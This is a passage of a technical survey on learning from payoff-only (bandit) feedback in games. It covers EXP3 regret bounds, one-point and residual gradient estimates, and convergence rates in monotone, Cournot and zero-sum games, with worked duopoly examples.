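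Auer and colleagues' original version uses payoffs between 0 and 1 instead of losses, which makes deliberate exploration necessary. Playing an action can only raise its weight, even if the payoff is poor, so the player can settle on an early favourite and stop trying a better action. They therefore have the player choose uniformly at random in a small fraction of rounds. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the fraction in their bound is about 3.7%. With losses, playing an action can only lower its weight, which makes the neglected actions more likely to be chosen. The version in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) uses losses and doesn't add uniform random play.

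### Why the regret grows with the number of actions

In the regret bound for multiplicative weights, the second term, the regret from overreacting, comes from squared losses: in each round it is at most η/2 times the sum of the squared losses of all actions, each multiplied by the probability of playing it. With full information and losses between 0 and 1, that sum is at most 1. With importance weighting, the squared estimate averages at most 1/p(a), and multiplying by p(a) gives at most 1 for each action. With K actions the sum is therefore at most K, and

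regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The best η gives a regret bound of √(2KT ln K), the same as in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, compared with √(2T ln K) under full information. The estimates for rare actions are extremely noisy, but the player gives those actions so little probability that the noise raises the regret bound by only a factor of √K. To guarantee the same regret per round, the player needs K times as many rounds.

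| Actions | Rounds for a regret of 0.01 per round, full information | Same, payoff only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| 10 | 46,000 | 460,000 |
| 100 | 92,000 | 9.2 million |

No algorithm can avoid this loss. Suppose one unknown action has an average payoff ε higher than the other K − 1 actions. Detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² plays of an action, so testing all K actions takes about K/ε² rounds. If ε is about √(K/T), the game ends before the player has found the better action, and the player has lost about ε per round, or √(KT) in total. With full information, the player sees the payoff of every action in every round, so it can test them all at once. Auer and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some payoffs cause an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 when T is at least K.

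Later algorithms closed the remaining gap, a factor of √(ln K), between the lower bound and EXP3. Lecture notes from MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) give one that replaces exponential weights with a rule based on Tsallis entropy and reaches order √(KT). An action's probability then falls roughly as the inverse square of its estimated shortfall, much more slowly than under exponential weights, so the player keeps trying actions that look bad. The best possible regret is thus of order √(T log K) with full information and √(KT) with payoff-only feedback.

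These bounds apply to expected regret, and a single run of EXP3 can go much worse. Auer and colleagues calculate that the player's total payoff has a variance of order T^(3/2), so its standard deviation is of order T^(3/4), and an unlucky player's regret can be just as large. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (2024) cites a worse result for the version without random exploration, where regret can be proportional to T with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. This can happen if an action loses nearly all its probability early on and later becomes the best one, when the player rarely tries it.

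One remedy, from Auer and colleagues, adds a bonus to each action's estimate that grows as the action's probability falls. The regret is then of order √(KT), up to logarithms, with high probability. Another remedy, called implicit exploration, divides the payoff by p(a) + β instead of p(a), where β is a small constant. If the player earns 1 from an action with probability 0.001, the ordinary estimate is 1,000, but with β = 0.01 it is about 91. This makes the estimate too low on average but greatly reduces its variance. A player who learns from payoffs with continuous actions also has to accept some bias to reduce variance.

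### Estimating a gradient from one payoff

A firm that can choose any output between 0 and 9 cannot try them all, and the probability of any exact output may be zero, so there is nothing to divide by. It can instead perturb its output a little and see what happens. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, give an estimate that needs only one payoff per round. The player draws a random direction z of length 1, plays x + δz instead of x, and estimates its gradient as

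(d/δ) · (payoff received) · z,

where δ is the query radius and d is the number of quantities the player controls. For a firm that sets one output, d is 1 and z is +1 or −1.

Suppose two firms sell in a market where each unit earns 9 minus the total output, so the first firm's profit is x₁(9 − x₁ − x₂). If both produce 2, each earns 10, and the first firm's gradient is 9 − 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. With a radius of 0.1 and the rival fixed at 2, the first firm either produces 2.1, earns 10.29 and estimates +102.9, or produces 1.9, earns 9.69 and estimates −96.9. The average of the two estimates is exactly 3, but each is off by about 100. The firm needs about 10,000 plays to estimate its gradient with a standard error of 1.

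A firm that knew how demand responds to its output would need far fewer plays. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Cournot competition, where each firm sees the market price but doesn't know this response. If the firm knew that each extra unit lowers the price by 1, it could subtract its output of 2 from the price of 5 and get the gradient of 3 without exploring.

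The estimates are noisy because they multiply the whole payoff by the random direction, even though only the 0.6 difference between 10.29 and 9.69 contains information about the gradient. If the firm first subtracted 10 from its profit, the two estimates would be 2.9 and 3.1.

### The smoothed payoff and its bias

The one-point estimate is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a slightly different function, the smoothed payoff, which at each point is the average of the payoff over all points within δ. With one output, the derivative of that average is

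[u(x + δ) − u(x − δ)] / (2δ),

by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The estimate is u(x + δ)/δ half the time and −u(x − δ)/δ the other half, so its average is the same expression. Flaxman and colleagues prove the general case with Stokes' theorem, where d/δ appears because it is the ratio of surface to volume of a ball with radius δ. The payoff doesn't even have to be differentiable.

When the payoff is smooth, the smoothed gradient is the average of the true gradients nearby, so its error is at most of order δ. In the duopoly the error is zero, because the gradient falls at a constant rate and the differences on either side cancel. Suppose instead that producing more than 2 requires overtime, which costs an extra 2(x₁ − 2)². The true gradient at 2 is still 3, but the estimates average 2.9 when δ = 0.1 and 2 when δ = 1.

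In a game, a player's rivals perturb their actions too, so the smoothed payoff also averages over their perturbations. Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff (2021), in *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games*, point out that the players are in effect following noisy gradients in a slightly perturbed game. Under mild smoothness conditions, if the original game is strongly monotone and δ is small enough, the perturbed game is also strongly monotone, and its equilibrium is within a distance of order δ of the original one.

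### Choosing the radius

A smaller radius reduces the bias but increases the noise, because the player divides by δ. The variance grows as 1/δ². In the duopoly without overtime, with the rival fixed, the numbers are:

| Radius | The two estimates | Plays for a standard error of 1 | Profit lost per play | Total profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +12, −6 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 0.1 | +102.9, −96.9 | about 10,000 | 0.01 | about 100 |
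| 0.01 | +1,003, −997 | about 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | about 100 |

The profit lost per play to exploration is 10, the profit at an output of 2, minus the average profit at the two perturbed outputs. This loss shrinks in proportion to δ², but the number of plays needed grows in proportion to 1/δ², so a smaller δ doesn't reduce the total loss much. It does make learning slower, and in the meantime the firm produces about 2 when it could earn more by producing 3.5.

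In practice, players take a small step after every estimate instead of standing still for 10,000 rounds, and the noise averages out along the way. This works only if the step size and the radius shrink at compatible speeds. Bravo and colleagues show that, in games that satisfy their strict version of monotonicity, play converges to equilibrium with probability 1 if both shrink to zero and three conditions hold. The steps must add up to infinity, so that players can move any distance from where they start. The sum of step × radius, which measures the accumulated bias, must be finite, and so must the sum of (step/radius)², which measures the accumulated noise. If the step in round n is 1/n and the radius is n^(-1/3), the terms of both finite sums are n^(-4/3), so neither error dominates. By round 1,000 the radius is a tenth of its initial value and the step is a thousandth.

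Flaxman and colleagues make a similar tradeoff in choosing δ when they bound a single player's regret against an arbitrary sequence of concave payoff functions. Gradient estimates of size 1/δ cause regret of order √T/δ, and playing a distance δ from the intended point adds regret of at most order δ per round, or δT in total. The two terms are equal when δ is T^(-1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4) if the payoffs have bounded slopes. With gradient feedback, the regret is of order √T.

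Much of that gap comes from the algorithm, not the feedback. Lin and colleagues report that later payoff-only methods reach √T regret for concave payoffs, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension. For smooth, strongly concave payoffs, the feedback does change how regret grows, from log T with gradients to √T with payoffs alone.

### Keeping the queries feasible

A firm at an output of 0 cannot play −0.1. Bravo and colleagues solve this by moving the base point slightly towards a point p in the interior of the action set before perturbing it. If a ball of radius r around p fits inside the set, the player plays

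(1 − δ/r) · x + (δ/r) · (p + rz),

which is a weighted average of two allowed points and therefore allowed itself. With outputs between 0 and 9, p = r = 4.5 and a radius of 0.1, a firm at 0 moves its base point to 0.1 and plays 0 or 0.2. But the adjustment also affects firms that are nowhere near the boundary. Two firms at 2 move their base points to about 2.06, where the gradient is 2.83 instead of 3. This adds another bias of order δ.

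Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, like Flaxman and colleagues, instead keep the base point inside a slightly smaller copy of the action set, moving it only when it gets too close to the edge. Lin and colleagues draw the query from an ellipsoid that always fits inside the action set, so the player can explore widely where there is room and only a little towards a nearby boundary. Their estimate divides by a matrix instead of a single radius. It has a better trade-off between bias and variance than the estimate from a spherical perturbation, but each update requires solving a harder optimization problem.

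### Why a second query can mislead

Since the noise comes from the level of the payoff, a player could cancel it by querying twice, at x + δz and x − δz, and using the difference. *Bandit Convex Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2019) describes both this two-point estimate and the one-point version. In the duopoly, if the rival stays at 2, the first firm needs only two plays instead of 10,000 to estimate its gradient, and the result is exact: (10.29 − 9.69)/0.2 = 3.0.

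But the rival is learning too, so its output can change between the first firm's two queries. Suppose it falls from 2.1 to 1.9. The first firm earns 2.1 × 4.8 = 10.08 in the first query and 1.9 × 5.2 = 9.88 in the second, so it estimates a gradient of (10.08 − 9.88)/0.2 = 1.0. The rival's cut raised the price in the second query, and the firm wrongly attributes the extra profit to its own lower output. Bravo and colleagues conclude that such methods do not apply in games unless the players communicate a good deal.

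This is a little too strong, because the estimate depends on how the players' perturbations are related. If the rival had moved from 1.9 to 2.1 instead, the estimate would have been 5.0. When both firms choose their directions independently, 1.0 and 5.0 are equally likely and average 3.0, and averaging four pairs of queries gives a standard error of 1. If both firms always query high first and then low, however, they measure 1.0 every time, which is the rate at which each firm's profit changes when both raise output together. Firms that followed this estimate would each settle at an output of 2.25, which maximizes their joint profit, instead of the equilibrium output of 3.

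Even with independent directions, the errors may not cancel exactly. After the first query, the rival may adjust its output in response to the profit it just saw, which depended on the first firm's direction. To prevent this, players have to agree on which rounds form a pair and keep their base points fixed between the two.

### Reusing the previous payoff

Huang and Hu (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Learning in Continuous Games via Residual Pseudogradient Estimates*, get most of the benefit without a second query. They subtract the payoff from the previous round, which the player already has:

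(d/δ) · (payoff now − payoff in the previous round) · z.

Subtracting the old payoff doesn't change the estimate's average. The player draws a new z after seeing the old payoff, so that payoff enters with a plus sign as often as with a minus sign. The estimate therefore remains unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed payoff, even though the rivals have moved since. If the rival stays at 2 and the first firm perturbs around 2, the estimate is 0 when the firm repeats its previous output and 6 when it switches, which averages 3.

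| Estimate | Rounds for a standard error of 1, rival fixed | Same, rival also exploring |
|---|---|---|
| One-point | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Two-point, independent directions | 2 | 8 |
| Residual | 9 | 17 |

These counts assume that both firms perturb by 0.1 around an output of 2. During learning, the base points also move, and a large estimate causes a large step, which changes the next payoff and can cause another large estimate. Huang and Hu show that the noise stays bounded if the step size shrinks faster than the radius, because each estimate then has less and less effect on the next. Players can therefore shrink the radius almost as fast as the step, for example as n^(-0.9) with a step of 1/n, which would violate the noise condition for one-point estimates. This reduces bias and speeds up convergence in strongly monotone games. In a simulation of heating control in several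 buildings, Huang and Hu's algorithms also converged faster than earlier payoff-only methods and had less noisy estimates.

The residual estimate reduces noise only while payoffs change gradually. If a sudden shift in demand raises the firm's profit by 5 regardless of its output, that round's estimate will be off by 50 when the radius is 0.1.

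## How much slower is payoff-only learning in games with continuous actions?

In a strongly monotone game, players who see noisy gradients of their payoffs can bring their squared distance from the equilibrium down at a rate of T^(-1) after T rounds. For players who see only their own payoffs, Bravo and colleagues proved the first rate, T^(-1/3), in 2018. Later proofs improved it to T^(-1/2), and no algorithm can do better when payoffs are noisy. Leaving out constants, getting within a typical distance of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds with noisy gradients and 100 million with payoffs alone.

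### The first convergence proof

In Bravo and colleagues' algorithm, every player updates its base point after each round by mirror descent, using its one-point gradient estimate. Mirror descent is a family of update rules that includes projected gradient ascent and multiplicative weights. The players don't coordinate and don't need to know that they are in a game.

If the game is strictly monotone and the step and the query radius shrink at compatible speeds, the actions converge to equilibrium with probability 1. The proof tracks the players' distance from equilibrium. The true gradients pull the players inward. In each round, the bias of the estimates pushes them outward by at most a multiple of step × radius, and the noise by at most a multiple of (step/radius)². The conditions on the two schedules keep the sum of these outward pushes finite over infinitely many rounds. The current distance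 plus all the pushes still to come never rises on average and never goes below zero, so it converges. The distance must then shrink to zero. If the players stayed away from equilibrium, the inward pull would have at least some fixed strength in every round, and because the steps add up to infinity, its total effect would be infinite.

This argument gives no convergence rate, because in a strictly monotone game the pull can be arbitrarily weak close to equilibrium. In a strongly monotone game, the pull is proportional to the distance from equilibrium.

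### Where the exponent comes from

Let E be the expected squared distance from equilibrium, γ the step, r the query radius and β the strong monotonicity constant. Bravo and colleagues show that after one more round

new E ≤ (1 − βγ) · E + B · γ · r + V · γ²/r²,

where B and V depend on the game. V grows with the square of the largest payoff and the square of the number of quantities each player controls. E stops shrinking when the pull, βγE, equals the two pushes. Dividing by βγ and taking steps of order 1/T gives, up to constants,

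error ≈ r + 1/(T r²).

The two terms are equal when r = T^(-1/3), which makes the error T^(-1/3) as well. Learning from noisy gradients involves no bias and no division by the radius, so the error is 1/T.

But the bias term is too pessimistic. A gradient error of size r raises the squared distance by an amount proportional to γ · r · (distance from equilibrium), and the proof replaces that distance by the largest one the action sets allow. Near equilibrium the distance is small, and so is the push. If the distance is D, the pull is of order βD² and the push of order rD, so the pull wins until D is about r/β. The bias therefore contributes r² to the squared distance, not r:

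error ≈ r² + 1/(T r²).

The terms are now equal when r = T^(-1/4), and the error is T^(-1/2). After a million rounds, leaving out constants, the two formulas give:

| Query radius | Noise, 1/(T r²) | Total if the bias costs r | Total if the bias costs r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

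The r² term would remain even if the estimates had no bias, because players who perturb their actions by r are that far from their base points. In a Cournot game with a linear price, for instance, smoothing leaves the gradients unchanged, so the estimates have no bias. The firms could keep a large radius and their base points would converge at T^(-1), but their actual output would keep varying around those points by the radius.

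### A faster rate for the same algorithm

Bravo and colleagues knew that a single player could reach T^(-1/2) and expected that matching this rate in games would require a more sophisticated estimate. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues showed in 2022 that the original estimate is good enough. The players in effect follow noisy gradients in the smoothed game, whose equilibrium is at a squared distance of at most order r² from the true one. The squared distance from their actions to the smoothed equilibrium shrinks at a rate of 1/(T r²), and adding the two terms gives the formula above.

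This only works if the smoothed game is also strongly monotone, which takes an extra assumption. A player's estimate averages its own action over the inside of a ball but its rivals' actions over the surface, so each player's smoothed gradient comes from a slightly different average. Strong monotonicity is a condition on all the gradients together, so this mismatch could break it. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues therefore assume that the game's Jacobian, the table of how each gradient responds to each action, changes at most in proportion to the change in the actions. The mismatch is then of order r, and the smoothed game stays strongly monotone when r is small enough. A single player has no rivals to average over and doesn't need the assumption. The direct argument, which weighs a pull of βD² against a push of rD, doesn't use it either, so the assumption seems to be needed only for this proof.

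Constant factors can make payoff-only learning much slower than the exponent alone suggests. In the duopoly where each unit earns 9 minus the total output and each firm produces between 0 and 9, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues' theorem guarantees a typical distance of 0.01 from equilibrium after about 3 × 10^17 rounds. That is a worst-case bound. A rough calculation from the noise near equilibrium gives about 80 billion rounds, which is still 800 times the 100 million that the exponent alone suggests. The gap arises mostly because the one-point estimate multiplies a firm's whole payoff, which is 9 at equilibrium, by a random direction.

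### Barrier functions and ellipsoidal queries

Lin and colleagues reached T^(-1/2) in 2021 with a different algorithm, which needs no assumption about the Jacobian. It uses a barrier function, which is nearly flat in the middle of the action set and rises to infinity at the edge. For a firm that produces between 0 and 1, they use −log(x) − log(1 − x). The curvature of the barrier determines how far the firm may explore. The radius is at most

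1/√(1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²),

which is 0.35 at an output of 0.5 and 0.01 at an output of 0.01. With several quantities, the same rule gives the ellipsoid from which the player draws its query.

The barrier alone wouldn't make the radius shrink over time, so Lin and colleagues add a term to the curvature that grows like √t. Once this term dominates, the radius shrinks like t^(-1/4). In the update, the same term penalises moving far from the current base point, which makes the effective step shrink like 1/t. The barrier handles the edges, and away from them the algorithm follows the schedule that minimises r² + 1/(T r²), which determines the exponent.

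The algorithm also limits a player's regret when its opponents don't use it. If the player's payoffs are smooth and strongly concave, its regret is of order d√T up to logarithms, where d is the number of quantities it controls. Lin and colleagues call the method doubly optimal because both its regret and its convergence rate are the best possible.

All these rates hold in expectation, and Bravo and colleagues left open whether they hold in individual runs. For strongly monotone games, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* proves a T^(-1/2) rate with high probability, using a similar algorithm.

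### Why payoff-only players can't beat T^(-1/2)

The lower bound comes from Ohad Shamir, who in 2013 studied a single player maximising a smooth, strongly concave function from noisy payoffs. As Lin and colleagues report it, no payoff-only algorithm can approach the best action faster than d/√T in squared distance. Shamir's problem is a strongly monotone game with one player, so no payoff-only algorithm can guarantee a faster rate for all strongly monotone games. The algorithms above show that having several players learn at once does not worsen this rate.

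The bound arises because a smooth payoff function is flat at its maximum. Adding a bump of height order ε² and width order ε near the maximum changes the slope by order ε, which is enough to move the best action by order ε, but it changes no action's payoff by more than order ε². If the noise has variance 1, telling the two functions apart takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds. After T rounds, the player therefore can't rule out an error of order T^(-1/4), or T^(-1/2) in squared distance. A player who saw a noisy slope would only have to detect a difference of order ε, which takes about 1/ε² rounds and gives a squared distance of order T^(-1).

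This argument requires noisy payoffs. A single player with exact payoffs could estimate the slope by querying two nearby points in successive rounds. In a game, this is harder because the rivals' actions also change between rounds, and the lower bound leaves open whether players with exact payoffs could do better.

### Cournot competition and Kelly auctions in simulation

Lin and colleagues compare their algorithm with Bravo and colleagues' in simulated Cournot markets. Between 10 and 100 firms produce up to 1 unit each, at unit costs drawn between 0 and 1. The price starts at 10 or 20 and falls by 0.05 or 0.10 for every unit sold. After 1,000 rounds, they measure the distance to equilibrium divided by one plus the size of the equilibrium, averaged over ten runs. Four of their sixteen settings:

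| Firms | Starting price | Fall per unit | Error, Bravo and colleagues | Error, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.11 |

The experiments don't clearly support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that their algorithm outperforms the older one. The new algorithm is closer to equilibrium in seven settings and the older one in nine, including all eight with a starting price of 20. In those eight, the new algorithm's error is between 0.37 and 0.46, about what it would be if every firm had stayed at the algorithm's starting point of half its capacity. This may be because the experiments use the same step sizes at both price levels, while the theorem requires steps inversely proportional to the largest payoff. The older algorithm was also at a disadvantage, since its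 steps were about a third of the minimum that Bravo and colleagues' theorem requires in this game.

The markets are also an odd test of convergence. In fifteen of the sixteen settings, a firm would still profit from producing more when every firm is at full capacity, so at equilibrium each firm produces the maximum of 1. In those settings, neither algorithm has to find a balance between opposing incentives, which is what strong monotonicity is about. The new algorithm's updates also take more computing time.

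In another experiment, 10 to 100 bidders compete in a Kelly auction, where a provider divides a resource such as bandwidth in proportion to the bids. Each bidder sees the share it won but not the others' bids. Lin and colleagues again report an advantage for their algorithm. The game is strongly monotone, but with 100 bidders and budgets of 1, the constant in their analysis is below one millionth. They set the older algorithm's step in round t to the inverse of this constant divided by 20t, so the first step multiplies the gradient estimate by more than 50,000, though no bid can exceed 1. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues' guarantee is no more practical, since the number of rounds it requires grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the constant.

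### A second payoff per step

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium*, restore the T^(-1) rate by giving each player two payoffs per step. All players perturb their actions and record their payoffs, then all play their base points and record their payoffs again. Each player multiplies the difference between its two payoffs by its own perturbation and divides by the variance of the perturbations.

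Suppose the two firms in the duopoly have base points of 2, where each earns 10, and both perturb by 0.1 in independent directions. If the first firm produces 2.1 and its rival 1.9, the first firm earns 10.5 and estimates a gradient of (10.5 − 10)/0.1 = 5. The four combinations of directions give 5.0, 5.0, 0.8 and 1.2, which average to the true gradient of 3. With a radius of 0.01, the estimates lie between about 1 and 5, whereas one-point estimates would be around ±1,000. Because the noise no longer grows as the radius shrinks, the players can shrink the radius as fast as 1/t. The error formula then becomes r² + 1/T, which is of order T^(-1).

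This requires all players to explore in the same rounds, return to their base points in the same rounds, and keep those points fixed in between. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues also note that two-point methods require explicit coordination. They see a practical use where players observe their competitors' actions and can evaluate their own loss at other points.

The payoffs also have to be exact, or at least contain the same random error both times. If each firm's profit fluctuates by about 1 from round to round for reasons unrelated to output, at a radius of 0.01 the difference between two profits produces an error of more than 100 in the estimate. The estimate's variance again grows as 1/r², and the rate returns to T^(-1/2).

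### Games that are not strongly monotone but still pull inward

Strong monotonicity is a condition on the gradients at every pair of action profiles. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour only compare each profile with the equilibrium. They call an equilibrium strongly variationally stable if, from everywhere in the action set, the gradients push play towards it with a strength at least proportional to the distance. Every strongly monotone game has such an equilibrium, but so do some games that aren't monotone. In one example, three players choose numbers between −1 and 2, and each has a cost equal to the product of all three numbers plus the square of its own. The game isn't monotone around (2, 1, 2), but the gradients push play towards (0, 0, 0) from every starting point. If the payoffs are smooth enough, payoff-only players in games with a strongly variationally stable equilibrium reach T^(-1/2) with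 one payoff per step and T^(-1) with two, the same exponents as in strongly monotone games.

Shared constraints slow players down. Electricity producers, for example, may have to fit their combined output through one transmission line, so what one may produce depends on the others. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) handles linear constraints of this kind by adding a fictitious player who sets a price for breaking them. This player's payoff is linear in the price, so the enlarged game is monotone but not strongly monotone, even if the original game was. A small penalty on the price restores strong monotonicity but shifts the equilibrium, so the players have to phase the penalty out. The exponent in the convergence rate falls to just under 1/4 with one payoff per step and just under 1/2 with two.

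Cournot games can also fail to be monotone. Shi and Zhang (2019), in *No-Regret Learning in Cournot Games*, give an example with four firms, a unit cost of 0.05 and a price equal to 1 minus total output, or zero if output exceeds 1. Above that point, a firm's gradient stays at −0.05, which breaks monotonicity. They prove that play still converges to the unique equilibrium if every firm uses some no-regret algorithm, not necessarily the same one. The proof requires the price function to be concave and decreasing until it reaches zero, and the costs to be convex.

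In Shi and Zhang's comparison, firms that see their gradients and use mirror descent converge at T^(-1/2), while firms that see only their profits and use Flaxman and colleagues' algorithm converge at T^(-1/4). Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate and 100 million at the second. They suggest that market designers could use such figures to judge the benefit of releasing more information.

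The gap between these rates reflects the two particular algorithms more than the value of gradient information. The rates match the regret bounds divided by T, which are √T/T with gradients and T^(3/4)/T for Flaxman and colleagues' payoff-only method. Later payoff-only algorithms achieve regret of order √T, so if dividing by T also gives their rates, most of the gap disappears.

The convergence is also weaker than last-iterate convergence. Shi and Zhang call it convergence in measure, and it allows firms to stray from equilibrium in a vanishing share of rounds. For example, a firm could produce nothing in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Any result about all no-regret algorithms has to allow some rare deviations, because no-regret guarantees don't exclude them.

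### Merely monotone games

When the gradients push play neither toward equilibrium nor away from it, as in matching pennies, even the first proof fails because it needs strict monotonicity. In 2019, Tatarenko and Kamgarpour gave a payoff-only algorithm that converges to equilibrium in merely monotone games, but they did not give a rate. Lin and colleagues later judged that existing techniques could not establish a last-iterate rate for payoff-only players in these games. They asked for a rate in terms of a gap function, which would measure how much the players could still gain.

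*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* gives a rate of T^(-1/4), but in a different measure. In round t, its algorithm uses a step of order t^(-3/4) and a query radius of order t^(-1/4). The two disturbances in the proof, step × radius and (step/radius)², are then both of order 1/t, and each adds up to about log T over T rounds. These sums bound the final error multiplied by step × T, which is T^(1/4), so the error is at most of order (log T)/T^(1/4). No larger step would keep both sums this small. Against arbitrary opponents, the player's regret is of order T^(3/4).

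The error in this result is a Bregman divergence. For a convex function p, the Bregman divergence between two points is how far p at one point lies above its tangent line at the other. If p is x², this is the squared distance. But the theorem requires p to have no more curvature than the players' costs, up to a constant factor. Where the costs have little curvature, p must too, so the divergence can be tiny even when the players are far from equilibrium.

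In an extreme case, the divergence measures nothing. For a player whose cost is x², the paper suggests p = x, which is its own tangent line. The divergence is then zero wherever the player is, and a bound of T^(-1/4) on it is no guarantee at all. (With p = x² the measure would be fine, but that game is strongly monotone and the faster rate applies.)

In less extreme cases the guarantee is meaningful but weak. Suppose two players choose x and y between −1 and 1, and the first earns −x⁴ − xy while the second earns −y⁴ + xy. This game is monotone, and its only equilibrium is (0, 0). With p = x⁴, the divergence at a distance of x from equilibrium is 3x⁴, so a divergence of order T^(-1/4) allows a distance of order T^(-1/16). If the second player is at distance y from 0, the first can gain about 0.47 · y^(4/3) by moving away from 0, so the exploitability can be of order T^(-1/12). At that rate,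 reaching an exploitability of 0.01 would take about 10^24 rounds, compared with 100 million at the headline rate of T^(-1/4).

Linear payoffs have no curvature, so the theorem allows only linear functions p, whose divergence is always zero. The paper therefore adds a penalty to the payoffs and proves a rate of T^(-1/6) in another measure, the sum of what each player would gain by switching to its own equilibrium strategy. In matching pennies that sum is always zero. If the players use (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3), the first would lose 0.08 by switching to (0.5, 0.5) and the second would gain 0.08, although the duality gap is 0.6. The sum is also zero in every other zero-sum matrix game whose equilibrium uses all the actions, so the rate does not bound exploitability in those games.

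This also affects the conversion by Fiegel and colleagues, who took the T^(-1/4) rate to be in Kullback–Leibler divergence and derived a T^(-1/8) rate for the duality gap from it. The Bregman divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence only if p is the negative entropy, which has more curvature than is allowed when payoffs are linear, as in a matrix game.

The table collects the rates for continuous games. Only the rows in squared distance are directly comparable.

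| Games | Feedback | Measure of error | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly monotone | payoff only | distance | converges, no rate | Bravo and colleagues |
| Strongly monotone | noisy gradient | squared distance | T^(-1) | Bravo and colleagues |
| Strongly monotone | payoff only | squared distance | T^(-1/3), since improved | Bravo and colleagues |
| Strongly monotone, smooth Jacobian | payoff only | squared distance | T^(-1/2) | Drusvyatskiy and colleagues |
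| Strongly monotone | payoff only | squared distance | T^(-1/2) | Lin and colleagues |
| Strongly variationally stable equilibrium | payoff only | squared distance | T^(-1/2) | Tatarenko and Kamgarpour |
| Strongly variationally stable equilibrium | two coordinated payoffs per step | squared distance | T^(-1) | Tatarenko and Kamgarpour |
| Cournot, concave price | gradient | convergence in measure | T^(-1/2) | Shi and Zhang |
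| Cournot, concave price | payoff only | convergence in measure | T^(-1/4) | Shi and Zhang |
| Monotone, curved payoffs | payoff only | Bregman divergence | T^(-1/4) | *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* |
| Monotone, linear payoffs | payoff only | gain from switching to equilibrium strategies | T^(-1/6) | *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* |

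## How much slower is it in two-player zero-sum games?

In a zero-sum matrix game, players who see their exact gradients can make both their average strategies and the strategies they actually play converge at a rate of T^(-1). Ignoring constants, this gives a duality gap of 0.01 after 100 rounds. When players see only sampled payoffs, their average strategies converge somewhat more slowly, and the strategies they actually play converge much more slowly. The table gives the best possible rates with sampled payoffs.

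| What converges | Rate, payoff only | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average strategies | T^(-1/2) | 10,000 |
| Strategies played, expected gap | T^(-1/3) | 1 million |
| Strategies played, root mean square gap or high probability | T^(-1/4) | 100 million |

### Why the averages slow down

Two players who run EXP3 each have regret of order √T, so the gap of their average strategies shrinks like T^(-1/2). In matching pennies, EXP3's regret bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 after about 440,000 rounds, compared with 55,000 for multiplicative weights with gradient feedback and 280 for its optimistic version. (The EXP3 figure is for strategies averaged over many runs as well as over rounds. EXP3-IX, the variant with implicit exploration, reaches the same exponent in individual runs.)

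Optimism relies on predicting the next gradient, and sampled payoffs make those predictions inaccurate. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads against an opponent with a fixed mixed strategy can get +1 in one round and −1 in the next, so the prediction errors stay large however slowly the players' strategies change. When payoffs are noisy, no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √T, because a game in which the second player has only one action is an ordinary bandit problem, where that limit already applies.

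### Seeing the expected payoff of one action

*More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits* (Wei and Luo, 2018) reaches T^(-3/4) for the averages, but with richer feedback. Each player learns the payoff of the action it played, averaged over the opponent's mixed strategy. If the first player in matching pennies shows heads against (0.7, 0.3), it sees 0.4 instead of the +1 or −1 it would see in an actual game, but it still learns nothing about tails.

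The algorithm predicts that each action's payoff will be the same as the last time the player chose it, and importance-weights only the prediction error. Suppose the player chooses heads with probability 0.6, and its payoff was 0.40 last time and is 0.38 now. The new estimate for heads is 0.40 − 0.02/0.6 ≈ 0.37, and the estimate for tails is its old payoff. With sampled payoffs, heads might have given +1 last time and −1 now, and the estimate would be 1 − 2/0.6 ≈ −2.3.

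With gradients, an opponent who moves by s per round adds order ηs² to the player's regret, and the negative term in the opponent's regret, of order s²/η, cancels it. With payoffs alone, the player's forecast of an action's payoff can be out of date, because the player may not have tried that action for many rounds. If the payoff drifted by s in each of k rounds, the squared error is k²s², which is k times the sum of the squared changes, ks². Wei and Luo therefore bound the errors by the sum of the absolute changes, so the opponent adds order ηs per round.

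When the movement s is small, ηs is larger than s²/η. The difference is at most of order η³ per round, and is largest when s is about η². The combined regret is then of order 1/η + η³T. Setting η = T^(-1/4) makes this of order T^(1/4), or T^(-3/4) per round. At that rate, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 460 rounds, ignoring constants.

Rakhlin and Sridharan earlier proposed a payoff-only method that required players to repeat each strategy four times in a row. They also asked whether players who see only the realised payoff could converge faster than T^(-1/2), which Wei and Luo left open. The bandit argument above rules this out in general for noisy payoffs, but the question remains interesting for games with fixed payoffs, where the only randomness comes from the players.

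### Why low regret keeps the players moving

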